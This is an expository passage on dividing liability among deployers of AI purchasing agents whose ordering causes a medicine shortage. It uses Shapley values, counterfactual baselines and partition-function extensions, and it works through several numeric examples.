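George and colleagues replace absence with a *move de rigueur*, an action that a norm prescribes for each agent in the situation. These actions must be consistent, so that no agents collide if everyone follows them. An agent that makes its prescribed move bears no responsibility for restricting others.

Their measure, feasible action-space reduction, counts the safe moves that one agent leaves open to another. If n₀ is the number the other agent would have had if the first had made its prescribed move, and n is the number it really had, the first agent's responsibility is

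(n₀ − n) / n₀

A positive result means the agent was "assertive", and a negative one means it was "courteous". One simulation has two cars in a lane, one behind the other. Both move forward one cell, which leaves each with five safe moves. George and colleagues then judge this manoeuvre against three norms.

| Prescribed move | Rear car's responsibility towards front car | Front car's responsibility towards rear car |
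|---|---|---|
| Stay put | (6 − 5) / 6 = 0.17 | (4 − 5) / 4 = −0.25 |
| Go forward one cell | (5 − 5) / 5 = 0 | (5 − 5) / 5 = 0 |
| Go forward two cells | (4 − 5) / 4 = −0.25 | (6 − 5) / 6 = 0.17 |

If the norm is that cars stand still, the rear car is at fault for crowding the front one. If the norm is that they move at two cells, the front car is at fault for holding up the rear one. The cars do the same thing in each row, so which one is at fault depends only on the norm.

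A lawyer may see nothing wrong with this. Negligence law compares what people did with what a careful person would have done, and Ferey and Dehez define their own baseline as the absence of wrongful conduct. If a rule said that purchasing agents should order cautiously when a medicine is scarce, caution would be the obvious baseline, and the rule would justify the shares of 5 and 7 for a reason both deployers could have known beforehand.

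Often there is no such rule. George and colleagues call defining prescribed moves for every scenario "non-trivial". *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agent's default might be to keep its speed and direction, or might come from a model of how pedestrians or drivers normally behave. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which divides credit among one agent's successive actions, compares each action with what the same agent typically does. Habit is a doubtful standard for liability, though, because an agent that always orders aggressively would owe nothing for doing it again.

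Contracts could also supply the defaults. Suppose that A's supply contract allowed aggressive ordering, B's required caution, and a court adopted both as defaults. Then v(∅) and v({A}) are both 2, while v({B}) and v({A, B}) are both 12. A becomes a null player and pays nothing, B pays 10, and the remaining 2 is baseline harm. A would save 5 million by persuading the court to adopt its contract's default.

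Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, tries to prevent such arguments by fixing the default in advance. Chen studies insurance that charges an agent for each risky action. The charge, or toll, is the risk of losses from the action minus the risk of losses from a safe default. The insurance contract specifies the default, so the operator can't choose another after seeing the toll. The default keeps the intent of the action but commits the operator to as little as possible. For example, the agent would save a draft instead of sending an email, or prepare a payment for approval instead of making it.

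For a purchasing agent, the matching default would be to draft an order and wait for someone to approve it. If approval came slowly, the effect would be almost the same as switching the agent off. The baseline harm could then approach 11, and patients could be in danger even though the default commits the operator to little.

Chen accepts Shapley-style divisions as legitimate alternatives to the toll. The toll is well defined only after the parties have fixed the default, the agent's later behaviour, the measure of risk, the unit over which exposures add up and the set of models of the environment. It also never falls below zero, so an operator gets no payment for reducing risk. Applying that convention to each step of the switched-off calculation would charge A 2 and B 1.5, a total of 3.5 for an attributable harm of 1. The shares can add up to the attributable harm only if negative amounts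 count too.

Even an agreed default can give the wrong answer if the analyst applies it to one agent at a time. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026), a robot and a pedestrian block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. Replacing only one of their actions with the default frees neither move, so neither agent appears responsible, but replacing both actions frees both moves. The but-for test fails in the same way. The remedy is to compare whole groups with the default, as a characteristic function does.

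### Outsiders who prevent what they can

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, need no list of prescribed actions. They assume that everyone outside the coalition does whatever would make the bad outcome least likely:

v(S) = the minimum of H(a, b) over every b open to the outsiders

Their example has two vehicles approaching a snowy junction from different directions. If neither brakes, they crash. If vehicle 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and vehicle 2 fails with probability 0.6. Neither vehicle in fact brakes. The harm here is the probability of a crash:

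- v({1, 2}) = 1, with neither braking
- v({1}) = 0.6, with only vehicle 2 braking
- v({2}) = 0.2, with only vehicle 1 braking
- v(∅) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, with both braking

The Shapley value then gives

- vehicle 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- vehicle 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88, the attributable part of the crash. Vehicle 1 bears more because it had the better chance of stopping. If vehicle 2 could have stopped with certainty, vehicle 1's share would be 0.4 and vehicle 2's would be 0.6.

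This baseline ties responsibility to what each party could have prevented. It also rules out negative shares, because holding one more party to its actual conduct never gives the others more ways to prevent the harm. In the medicine example, the best available conduct is caution, so the shares are again 5 and 7.

That agreement depends on how few options A and B have. Suppose that a cautious B could also have lent stock to other buyers, cutting the harm from A's aggressive ordering from 2 to 1. A's standalone harm then falls to 1, and the shares become 4.5 and 7.5. B pays an extra half million because it could have helped A's victims, though most legal systems would not require a competitor to give that help. The minimum also assumes that outsiders know what the coalition is doing and coordinate their response, which separate deployers can rarely do.

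Mu and Najib note that their measure is not generally additive across outcomes, so here too, splitting a claim can change what the deployers owe. Buying nothing may best prevent high emergency prices, while buying early may best prevent delayed treatment. No outsider could do both, but if the victims sued separately for each loss, the court would assume the ideal conduct in each case. The separate baseline harms would then add up to less than the baseline harm of a single claim, and the deployers would owe more.

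### Outsiders at their worst

A much more pessimistic assumption, the oldest in cooperative game theory, is that outsiders try to keep a coalition's payoff as low as possible. According to *Sewage Discharging in a Line* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), von Neumann and Morgenstern took a coalition's value to be the most it can guarantee its members. The alpha characteristic function uses the assumption about outsiders to make this definition precise. The resulting figure is useful to a group thinking of leaving a joint project, because the group can count on getting at least that much.

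When liability is apportioned, the members' conduct is already fixed, so only the worst-case assumption about outsiders carries over. The worst case is now the one that is worst for the victims, so v(S) is the maximum of H(a, b) over the outsiders' admissible actions, meaning those within their legal, contractual and technical limits. If aggressive ordering was admissible, v(S) is 12 for every coalition, including the empty one, so the attributable harm is 12 − 12 = 0.

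A deployer could defend this by saying that it couldn't control its rivals and had to plan for anything they were allowed to do. But both deployers can say this, and each then escapes liability by citing things the other was allowed to do, even if it never did them. Looser market rules allow more such conduct, so they reduce what each deployer owes.

Economists object to the alpha function on different grounds. Atay and Trudeau call it too pessimistic because it relies on threats that outsiders would have no reason to carry out. In one of their examples, three producers share a technology whose unit cost rises with output. Producer 1 can gain at least 1 even after the other two have taken all they want. But its alpha value is zero, because the others could produce so much, at a loss to themselves, that producer 1 would give up. Low values like this also enlarge the core, which makes it a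 weak test because a large core rules out few divisions. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) describes large cores as a well-known consequence of the alpha function.

### Outsiders who pursue their own interest

Chander and Tulkens proposed the gamma characteristic function, under which outsiders neither help nor attack the coalition. Each outsider acts separately and does what is best for itself. In the version that Liu and colleagues give,

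v(S) = the maximum, over the joint choices of S, of the total payoff to S

where each outsider j chooses the action that maximises its own payoff, given what everyone else does. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, justifies the function with a theory in which coalitions can freely merge or break apart and care about where they finally end up. Outsiders might also band together, which would change the figures again.

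This is the most realistic of the assumptions, and it may describe what would have happened better than any rule about what should have happened. To apply it, however, a court would need to know what each deployer gained from each way of ordering, and the table of harms in the medicine example does not include profits.

Suppose the evidence showed that aggressive ordering was more profitable whatever the rival did. A self-interested outsider would then order aggressively, and the baseline harm would be 12, the same as under the worst conduct. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' river case, a firm that considers only its own profit discharges sewage until it reaches its own capacity or the legal limit for the river, whichever comes first. Under this baseline, a firm has a stronger excuse for a harmful practice when the practice is more profitable.

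Suppose instead that aggressive ordering was profitable only when the rival also ordered aggressively. If A orders aggressively, B does too, so the harm counted against A alone is 12, and the same holds for B. The empty coalition has two stable outcomes, because each deployer does best by matching the other. If both are cautious, the baseline harm is 0 and each deployer's share is 6, but if both are aggressive, the baseline harm is 12 and neither is liable. Even a court that knew the deployers' incentives perfectly could not determine from them which baseline to use.

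Working out a new response for every coalition also takes a lot of work, since ten deployers already form 1,024 coalitions. *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games* (2019) reduces this work with an "eta" function, in which both members and outsiders keep strategies computed beforehand, but someone still has to justify those strategies.

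### Choosing first or choosing last

Atay and Trudeau study a simpler approach common in applied work. Outsiders maximise their own joint revenue, and the coalition chooses either before or after them, which gives each coalition an optimistic and a pessimistic value.

Whether choosing first is the optimistic or the pessimistic case depends on the externality, the effect that outsiders have on the coalition. With a negative externality, outsiders' actions leave the coalition fewer options, so choosing first is optimistic and choosing last is pessimistic. With a positive externality, such as a network that latecomers can join, choosing first is pessimistic, but choosing last is not always the best case. An earlier version of the paper, Atay and Trudeau's *Optimistic and Pessimistic Approaches for Cooperative Games* (2024), explains that a coalition might do better by sending some members ahead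 to lower the outsiders' costs. The outsiders would then produce more, which would lower the costs of the members who follow.

Suppose the supplier in the medicine market has a fixed stock of 10 units, A wants 8, and B wants 6. A gets 8 if it chooses first and 4 if it chooses last, while B gets 6 if first and 2 if last. The Shapley shares are 6 units for A and 4 for B, whether they are calculated from the optimistic values (8 and 6) or the pessimistic values (4 and 2).

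The shares agree because the two games are dual, meaning each coalition's value in one game is the total minus what the others get in the other game. Atay and Trudeau prove that the games are dual exactly when one group can choose first and the rest second, each selfishly, and still reach the best total. Here the buyers always reach it, since they use all 10 units in either order.

Duality also resolves part of the earlier dispute over A's conduct. The but-for figures of 8 and 10 are the dual of the standalone harms of 2 and 4, since 12 − 4 = 8 and 12 − 2 = 10, and both pairs give Shapley shares of 5 and 7. A court using the Shapley value therefore doesn't need to choose between them, but it must still decide what counts as caution, because both pairs depend on that choice.

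When the games are not dual, the order of choosing matters. Producer 1 in the rising-cost example gains 8 if it chooses first, but only 1 or 2 if it chooses last. Atay and Trudeau nonetheless show that if no coalition receives more than its optimistic value, every coalition receives at least its pessimistic one. A coalition S and the others could obtain together whatever they could obtain by choosing in turn, so the total is at least the others' optimistic value plus S's pessimistic value. If the others receive no more than their optimistic value, at least S's pessimistic value is left for S.

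A division that respects all the caps always exists when externalities are negative, but may not exist when they are positive. In another of the paper's examples, three producers must divide a total of 15, but their individual caps add up to only 7.

These results are about revenue and apply less well to third-party harm. In Atay and Trudeau's main model, outsiders change what a coalition can do but not what it earns from a given action. They say that when one group's actions directly affect another's revenue, someone must first determine whom to credit for the effect. For A and B, that means first deciding how to attribute the 6 million that arises only from their interaction, which was the original question.

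### Who bears the baseline harm?

The victims lost 12 million whichever baseline is used. If the deployers pay only for the attributable harm, the victims recover the full 12 million when the baseline is caution, 1 million when it is absence, and nothing when it is the worst admissible conduct.

Mu and Najib hold nobody responsible for the unavoidable part of a harm. In their example, a vehicle will certainly be late if it turns left and will be late with probability 0.2 if it turns right. If it turns left, it is responsible only for the difference, 0.8. This seems right for a risk that no available choice could have removed, and the same reasoning applies to the 0.12 chance of a crash on the snowy road.

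Part of the harm from a shortage could also be unavoidable. Suppose a factory fire added 3 million to the harm in every case, so that the four values were 3, 5, 7 and 15. The Shapley shares would still be 5 and 7, with 3 left over. A court that wanted the deployers to cover the whole 15 could split the 3 equally, for totals of 6.5 and 8.5, or in proportion to their shares, for totals of 6.25 and 8.75. The Shapley value gives no basis for choosing between these methods, because it divides only the harm above the baseline.

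The textbook convention of setting v(∅) to zero makes this choice implicitly. If an analyst enters 0 for the empty coalition and leaves the other values unchanged, the first deployer in each order is charged the 3 million, so the deployers split it equally. A third hospital group that bought from a separate supplier would then owe 1 million for a fire and a shortage to which it contributed nothing.

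A better response may be to look for a missing party. If the factory's owner carelessly caused the fire, adding the owner to the calculation would assign the 3 to the owner and leave A and B at 5 and 7. Only harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented would then stay with the victims, or with an insurer or public fund if one exists.

The 11 million of baseline harm in the switched-off case is different because two cautious agents would have prevented all of it, and both deployers could have run their agents cautiously. Leaving that loss with the patients would give the deployers credit for ordinary supply, as if it were a favour.

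A and B have opposite interests in how to divide the attributable harm, but both gain from a higher baseline harm. The victims, who are not players in the game, lose from it. An agreement between A and B about the default could settle what they owe each other, but a court would have little reason to hold the victims to it.

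## How can harm be divided when it depends on how the other deployers are grouped?

Even a court that knows what every outsider would have done may be unable to assign a single figure to a deployer's standalone harm, because the outsiders could have done the same things separately or in coordination. Economists handle this with a partition function, introduced by Robert Thrall and William Lucas in 1963, which gives a coalition a separate figure for each way the outsiders may be grouped. In *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017) give the example of a treaty whose value to its members depends on whether the countries outside it form a union or stay apart.

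In economics, a group is usually a set of parties that have agreed to act as one, but deployers can end up in a group without agreeing to anything. The same orchestrator, a program that schedules work for several agents, may run two hospital groups' agents. The two may license their agents from the same vendor, whose updates change both at once. Or they may share a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a supplier's ordering system accepts in a given period, which makes both wait and then order together.

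A separate example needs three deployers, because there must be at least two others to group. A, B and C run purchasing agents in another medicine market. When all three order aggressively, the harm is 12 million dollars. The baseline is cautious ordering. If B and C order cautiously through separate systems, their small orders arrive on different days, the stock recovers in between, and A's aggressive ordering does 2 million dollars of harm. If a shared orchestrator sends both cautious orders on the same morning, A's aggressive ordering leaves both sets of hospitals short at once, and the harm is 6 million dollars.

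| Coalition | Harm if the outsiders act separately | Harm if the outsiders are coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 7 | – |
| A and C | 7 | – |
| B and C | 6 | – |
| A, B and C | 12 | – |

When all three are cautious, no harm occurs however they are grouped, so the baseline harm is 0 and the attributable harm is 12. In symbols, v({A}; B | C) = 2 and v({A}; BC) = 6.

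A's standalone harm is calculated for a hypothetical week in which B and C ordered cautiously. A court can check their contracts to see whether they actually shared an orchestrator, which is good evidence of how they would have been grouped in that week but doesn't settle it. They might not have used the same orchestrator if they were ordering cautiously, particularly if they had bought it for its skill at stockpiling.

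### Where Shapley's conditions leave a gap

Let x stand for A's standalone harm, whatever it turns out to be. The six orders of counting then give A's share.

| Order | Harm added by A |
|---|---|
| A first (two orders) | x |
| B, then A, then C | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| C, then A, then B | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| A last (two orders) | 12 − 6 = 6 |

The average is (2x + 4 + 4 + 12) / 6, or (x + 10) / 3, so A owes 4 million if x is 2 and about 5.33 million if x is 6. B and C are in identical positions and split the rest equally.

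Without externalities, Shapley's four conditions fix every share, because the harm can be split into pieces, each divided equally among the deployers who contribute to it. The conditions don't fix the shares of the extra 4 million in A's second figure, which counts against A only when A is alone and B and C are coordinated. This extra harm leaves the total of 12 unchanged, so its shares must add up to zero. Symmetry requires B and C to have equal shares, but it doesn't relate their shares to A's. Neither B nor C is a null player, because either could remove the extra harm by leaving the orchestrator. A can therefore bear any part t of the extra harm, as long as B and C each get a credit of t/2.

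*The Stochastic Shapley Value for Coalitional Games with Externalities* (Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2017) traces the problem to the null player condition. Applied directly, the condition excuses a deployer only if no move it could make, including one from one outside group to another, would change any harm figure. Few deployers meet this test, so the condition rules out few ways of dividing the harm. Each rival extension of the Shapley value adds a further assumption to settle the division.

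### Leaving the grouping out

De Clippel and Serrano (2007), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, separate two effects of a party's departure. Suppose C leaves its coalition with A, is on its own at first, and then joins B. When C leaves, the harm counted against the coalition falls from 7 to 2. This drop of 5 is C's intrinsic marginal contribution. When C joins B, the harm counted against A rises from 2 to 6. This rise of 4 is an externality, because it occurs without any change in the membership of A's coalition.

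Their marginality axiom makes a party's share depend only on its intrinsic marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and anonymity (the requirement that names make no difference), it leaves exactly one rule, the externality-free value. This is the Shapley value calculated as though all outsiders always acted separately:

- A: (2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 6) / 6 = 4
- B: (3 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 5) / 6 = 4
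- C: the same as B, 4

A's share does not depend on the figure of 6, although marginality alone would allow it to. The 6 appears in none of the intrinsic contributions of B and C, so their shares cannot depend on it. Since the three shares must add up to 12, A's cannot depend on it either. Pham Do and Norde reached the same rule by keeping additivity and strengthening the null player condition, so that a party is null if it adds nothing when it moves from being on its own to joining a coalition.

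De Clippel and Serrano call the externality-free value "a fair compromise", but they don't recommend relying on it alone when externalities exist. They use it as a reference point and ask how far a reasonable rule could depart from it. For this they replace marginality with monotonicity: if all of a party's effects on coalitions, externalities included, are at least as large in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large too. For three parties i, j and k, let εᵢ be the change in i's standalone figure when j and k join up. If σᵢ is i's externality-free share, the lowest and highest shares are

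- lowest: σᵢ + [ min(0, εᵢ − εⱼ) + min(0, εᵢ − εₖ) ] / 6
- highest: σᵢ + [ max(0, εᵢ − εⱼ) + max(0, εᵢ − εₖ) ] / 6

In the example, ε is 4 for A and 0 for B and C. A's share must lie between 4 and 4 + 8/6 = 5.33, and B's and C's shares must each lie between 4 − 4/6 = 3.33 and 4. Only differences in ε between the deployers affect the width of these ranges. If B's and C's standalone harms also rose by 4 whenever the other two coordinated, the upper and lower bounds would be equal and each deployer would owe exactly 4. De Clippel and Serrano show that some rule reaches these bounds when there are three parties, but they don't know whether one does when there are more than three.

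Some rules within the bounds are very odd. One constructed example adds a small charge to the party most exposed to the externality, and the charge doesn't grow in proportion to the harm. Here, it would charge A about $7,000 extra if the court kept its figures in millions of dollars, but less than one cent if it kept them in dollars. This is a fair argument for requiring linearity, which makes shares scale with the unit of account.

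The bounds also raise a question of fairness, because every departure from the externality-free value makes A pay more and B and C pay less, even though B and C shared the orchestrator. A could reasonably object to paying for an arrangement it had no part in. B and C could answer that aggressive ordering is more dangerous in a market where others order in step, and that a buyer who knew this should have taken more care. That answer is persuasive if A knew about the shared orchestrator, but weak if the arrangement was confidential.

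### Averaging over the groupings

Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2004), in *Sharing the surplus*, use all the figures. They give each coalition a weighted average of its figures over every grouping of the outsiders, then calculate the ordinary Shapley value from those averages. The weight on a grouping is

Π (|T| − 1)! / (n − |S|)!

where n is the number of parties, |S| is the number in the coalition, and the product runs over the outside groups T. When A stands alone, B and C are either two groups of one, with weight (0! × 0!) / 2! = ½, or one group of two, with weight 1! / 2! = ½. A's standalone harm is then ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4, and the shares are

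- A: (4 + 10) / 3 = 4.67
- B and C: (12 − 4.67) / 2 = 3.67 each

The rule rests on four axioms, with efficiency built into the definition of a value. Linearity and the dummy player axiom, which adapts the null player condition, are familiar. Strong symmetry requires that swapping outsiders between groups, without changing the groups' sizes, must not change anyone's share. Given the other two axioms, this is equivalent to using some average of the groupings. The weights come from the axiom of similar influence, under which B and C must receive the same shares whether a gain to A depends on their being together or apart. Suppose the average gives weight *a* to the grouping in which B and C are together. If A can win a prize of 1 alone only when they are together, B and C get (2 − *a*)/6 each. If A can win it alone only when they are apart, they get (1 + *a*)/6 each. These shares are equal only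 when *a* is ½.

The ½ is thus based on a judgement about even-handedness, not on evidence about how often hospital groups share orchestrators. Macho-Stadler and colleagues defend their approach by saying it lets people argue about "principles rather than particulars", and they suggest that an international court could use the result as an arbitration offer.

Albizuri, Arin and Rubio proposed in 2005 that every grouping get the same weight, which may look simpler. With three deployers, this makes no difference. Suppose the court adds a fourth deployer, D, which bought from an unrelated supplier and affected nobody. B, C and D can be grouped in five ways.

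| Grouping of B, C and D | Weight under the formula | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| B and C together, D alone | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| B and D together, C alone | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| C and D together, B alone | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| All together | 1/3 | 1/5 |

B and C are together in two of the five groupings. The formula gives those two groupings a combined weight of ½, so A's standalone harm remains $4 million. Equal weighting gives them only 2/5, and A's standalone harm falls to $3.6 million. It returns to $4 million when D joins A's coalition, so D appears to have added $400,000 of harm and would owe about $33,000 for a shortage it had nothing to do with. The formula avoids this because, as Macho-Stadler and colleagues prove, adding a dummy player under it never changes what anyone else receives.

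De Clippel and Serrano object that averaging can give almost no weight to an important figure. In their example, 101 parties share a prize of 1, and party 1 could win the prize alone, but only if the other 100 all act separately. The average gives that grouping a weight of one in 100 factorial, a number with 158 digits, so party 1 receives almost exactly the same as everyone else. The externality-free value gives it 2/101, about double the share of any other party. The objection is strongest when there is reason to think the outsiders would have acted separately.

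The only application in *Sharing the surplus* is to climate agreements, using another team's estimates for six regions under all 203 possible groupings. The United States, Japan and the European Union together would gain 224.0 if the other three regions acted separately and 224.9 if those three formed a coalition of their own. This externality is less than half a percent, so the choice between these rules could hardly have affected that coalition's figure. The externality is much larger in the three-deployer example, where it triples A's standalone harm.

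### Treating the outsiders as one group

McQuillin (2008), in *The extended and generalized Shapley value*, goes to the opposite extreme from the externality-free value and uses only the figures for outsiders who have all joined together. A's standalone harm is 6, which gives

- A: (6 + 10) / 3 = 5.33
- B and C: (12 − 5.33) / 2 = 3.33 each

None of McQuillin's axioms mentions merged outsiders. Efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom are standard, and weak monotonicity prevents a member of a coalition from losing when that coalition's figure goes up. Under the rule of generalization, parties already in a group count as one party. The last axiom, recursion, concerns applying the rule to its own result, which is possible because a division of the bill among every possible set of groups is itself a partition function. The second application must leave the division unchanged,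 since McQuillin argues that "solving the solution should not change it".

The externality-free value fails this test. In the first round, A, B and C owe 4 each when they are separate. If B and C count as one party, A owes 6 and the pair owes 6. If A pairs with B or C, the pair owes 8 and the remaining deployer owes 4. The second round treats these amounts as the harms to be divided. A adds 4 when it comes first, 8 − 4 = 4 when it comes second, and 12 − 6 = 6 when it comes last, so its new share is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 6) / 6 = 4.67. A's share rises to 5 in the third round and 5.17 in the fourth, and approaches 5.33. McQuillin proves that repeatedly applying any of a broad class of rules, including the averaging value, leads to his own value in this way.

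He also reaches the rule through a bargaining process in which two randomly chosen groups merge each round and split the gain equally. As the number of rounds grows, the expected result approaches his value. He acknowledges that one could read his theorem as an impossibility result, since no rule meeting all the axioms can use all the information in the partition function.

Recursion makes sense for parties that can keep renegotiating, as defendants may do before a trial. It is harder to justify for a court, because once the court has ordered A to pay 4 million, nobody recalculates the shares using that judgment. Under the rule of generalization, it also matters who counts as a separate party. B and C owe 8 between them under the externality-free value, but they would owe only 6 if they persuaded the court that their shared orchestrator made them one deployer.

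### Every rule as a story about departures

Skibski and colleagues show how all these rules are related. They imagine the parties leaving the full coalition one at a time in random order. Each departing party either joins a group already outside or starts a new one, with some probability. Its share is the average amount by which its departure lowers the remaining coalition's figure. In the example, the only uncertain step comes when B and C both leave before A. The second to leave may or may not join the first, so A's standalone harm is either 6 or 2.

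The averaging value matches the Chinese restaurant process, a standard model in probability theory. Each new customer is equally likely to sit next to any customer already there or to start a new table, so the kth customer joins a table of b people with probability b/k and sits alone with probability 1/k. Larger groups therefore attract more newcomers. This may be a reasonable description of how software vendors gain customers, though Skibski and colleagues don't make that claim.

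They prove that a rule satisfies the direct translations of Shapley's four conditions exactly when some process of this kind produces it, though the "probabilities" in that process may be negative or greater than one. These numbers are true probabilities only if the rule is also monotonic, meaning that a party's share never falls when its contributions rise. The table compares the rules already described with one that Myerson proposed in 1977 and one that Hu and Yang proposed in 2010.

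| Rule | Weight on B and C being together | A's share | B's and C's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Clippel and Serrano | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 each |
| Hu and Yang | 2/5 | 4.53 | 3.73 each |
| Macho-Stadler and colleagues | 1/2 | 4.67 | 3.67 each |
| McQuillin | 1 | 5.33 | 3.33 each |
| Myerson | 2 | 6.67 | 2.67 each |

Myerson's rule puts a weight of 2 on coordination and −1 on separate action. If new evidence showed that A's conduct did 3 million of harm when the others acted separately, instead of 2 million, A's bill would fall from 6.67 million to 6.33 million. No court could defend lowering A's bill because A did more harm. Monotonicity, which rules this out, is therefore worth requiring. It keeps A's share between 4 and 5.33 million, and B's and C's shares between 3.33 and 4 million each.

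The theorem lets a court ask how likely B and C were to coordinate, which is closer to a question of fact than whether the similar influence axiom is more attractive than recursion. If an expert put the chance at 30%, A's standalone harm would be 3.2 and its share would be 4.4. None of the named rules produces that share, but the resulting allocation satisfies all of Shapley's translated conditions.

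### What happens when a deployer is removed

Another approach starts from balanced contributions, Myerson's principle of fairness between pairs. It requires B's presence to change A's share by the same amount as A's presence changes B's. Without externalities, this principle and efficiency together determine the Shapley value. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, prove that the same two conditions determine the averaging value when there are externalities. They prefer balanced contributions as a foundation to additivity, which they find technically attractive but less convincing as a principle of fairness.

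To apply the principle, we have to define what it means to remove a deployer. C's agent stays in the market when C is removed from the calculation, and it may still be coordinated with B's. Casajus and colleagues assume that the removed party is equally likely to join any particular outsider or to stay alone. With C removed, A's standalone harm is the average of 2 and 6, which is 4, B's is 3, and their joint harm is 7. A then owes 4 and B owes 3. With A removed, B and C owe 3 each. Adding B to the calculation raises A's share from 4 to 4.67, and adding A raises B's from 3 to 3.67, an increase of 0.67 in both cases.

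The other rules can pass the same test under different definitions of removal. If a removed deployer always stays alone, A and B would owe 3 and 4 without C, and the externality-free shares balance, with an increase of 1 on each side. If it always joins the remaining outsider, they would owe 5 and 2, and McQuillin's shares balance at 0.33. So in this example, which of the three rules satisfies the fairness principle depends on how removal is defined. Casajus and colleagues take their definition from earlier work arguing that only this definition preserves certain other properties of the Shapley value.

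In *Balanced Contributions in Networks and Games with Externalities*, Huettner (2026) finds a similar split when parties are connected by a network. One rule bases shares on what changes when a single link is cut, and another on what changes when a party withdraws from the network altogether. Without externalities, both rules give the same shares. In Huettner's example, party 3 receives a dollar whenever parties 1 and 2 are linked, and party 3 is also linked to party 1. If only the link between 1 and 3 is cut, party 3 still receives the dollar, so the single-link rule lets it keep the full amount. If party 1 withdraws, its link with party 2 is also lost and the dollar disappears, so the withdrawal rule gives each party a third. When everyone is linked to everyone else, the withdrawal rule gives the externality-free value.

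In deployers' systems, an engineer can remove either one connection between two agents or one whole agent, and a simulation of the shortage could give a different share in each case.

### What would a breakaway group expect?

The core is equally sensitive to assumptions about outsiders. De Clippel and Serrano discuss an example, prominent in work by the economist Eric Maskin, in which three parties together produce a public good worth 24. Every rule that satisfies efficiency, anonymity and a weak form of marginality divides this into 7.5, 8 and 8.5. A party that drops out gets 9 without contributing if the other two still cooperate, and 0 if they don't. Party 1, whose share is 7.5, therefore gains by leaving only if it thinks the chance that the others will cooperate is above 7.5/9, or five in six.

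Economists have usually fixed this expectation by assumption. Under the gamma assumption, the outsiders stay separate, and under the delta assumption, they form a single group. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, let a coalition hold any probabilities over the outsiders' groupings, including mistaken ones. They study identical parties that share a gain, mainly in the case where each coalition benefits when outsiders merge. An equal split is then in the core if two conditions hold. With three parties, each must think it sufficiently unlikely that the other two would merge. As the number of parties grows from n to n + 1, what a coalition expects to get by leaving must shrink to at most n/(n + 1) of what it was. From three parties to four, for instance, it must fall by at least a quarter.

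The justification for the shrinking expectations is that many outsiders are hard to coordinate. This is reasonable for countries negotiating a treaty but doubtful for deployers, because one orchestrator can serve a hundred customers as easily as two, and the customers need not know about each other.

The theorem doesn't cover A, B and C because they are not identical, but their case can be calculated directly. The ordinary core is empty whatever anyone expects about how the other deployers are grouped, since A and B together may pay at most 7 million and C at most 3 million, which leaves 2 million unpaid. The liability core instead requires each coalition to pay at least its standalone harm, the same inequality that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use for gains. If p is the probability that B and C would have been coordinated, A must pay at least 2 + 4p million.

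| Shares of A, B and C | Highest p at which the shares are in the liability core |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.50 |
| 4.67, 3.67, 3.67 | 0.67 |
| 5.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 0.83 |

McQuillin assumes that outsiders always act as one group, which means p is 1. A must then pay at least 6, and the only division in the liability core is 6, 3 and 3, so McQuillin's shares fail the test.

Once a harm has happened, no deployer can leave, so the liability core tests fairness, not stability. A court therefore needs the best available estimate of what B and C would have done, rather than what A believes about them, which a treaty negotiator would need to ask.

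Deployers can leave a group, or decline to join one, before any harm occurs. They choose their orchestrators and vendors, and they may choose whether to enter an insurance pool or an agreement on how to split future claims. De Clippel and Serrano model such choices in two stages. Parties first form groups, and a fixed rule then divides what each group produces. They find that the parties can settle into groups that leave them worse off in total, because the rule prevents them from bargaining for a better arrangement.

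If a court based A's standalone harm on the grouping it actually found, it would influence those early choices by rewarding B and C for moving to a shared orchestrator. The move would cut their shares from 4 million to 3.33 million each and raise A's to 5.33 million, even though it makes the market more fragile. Fixing the weight at ½ in advance would remove that reward, because B and C's software choices would no longer change the shares. But A would then owe 4.67 million even if B and C had never coordinated, which is 0.67 million more than it would owe under the actual grouping.

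## What changes when the harm itself is uncertain?

Every table so far has given one harm for each combination of conduct, and the uncertainty has been about what the other deployers would otherwise have done. But harm also depends on demand, so the same orders can empty the shelves one year and hurt nobody the next. Uncertainty about demand is easier for a court to handle because hospital records will eventually show whether demand rose, while no record can show what B would have ordered if it had not ordered aggressively.

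Suppose A's and B's orders hurt patients only when demand surges, which happens with probability 0.2 in any year. The harm in a surge year, in millions of dollars, is as follows.

| | B cautious | B aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 0 | 20 |
| **A aggressive** | 10 | 60 |

In a calm year the harm is 0 in every cell, so the averages over both kinds of year are 0, 2, 4 and 12, as in the original example.

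An ex post apportionment divides the harm once it is known. In a surge year, A adds 10 to the harm if counted first and 40 if counted after B, so A's share is the average, 25, and B's is 35. In a calm year, neither pays anything. Surges occur in one year in five, so over many years A pays an average of 0.2 × 25 = 5 per year and B pays 0.2 × 35 = 7. An ex ante apportionment, which divides the average harm of 12 beforehand, gives the same amounts.

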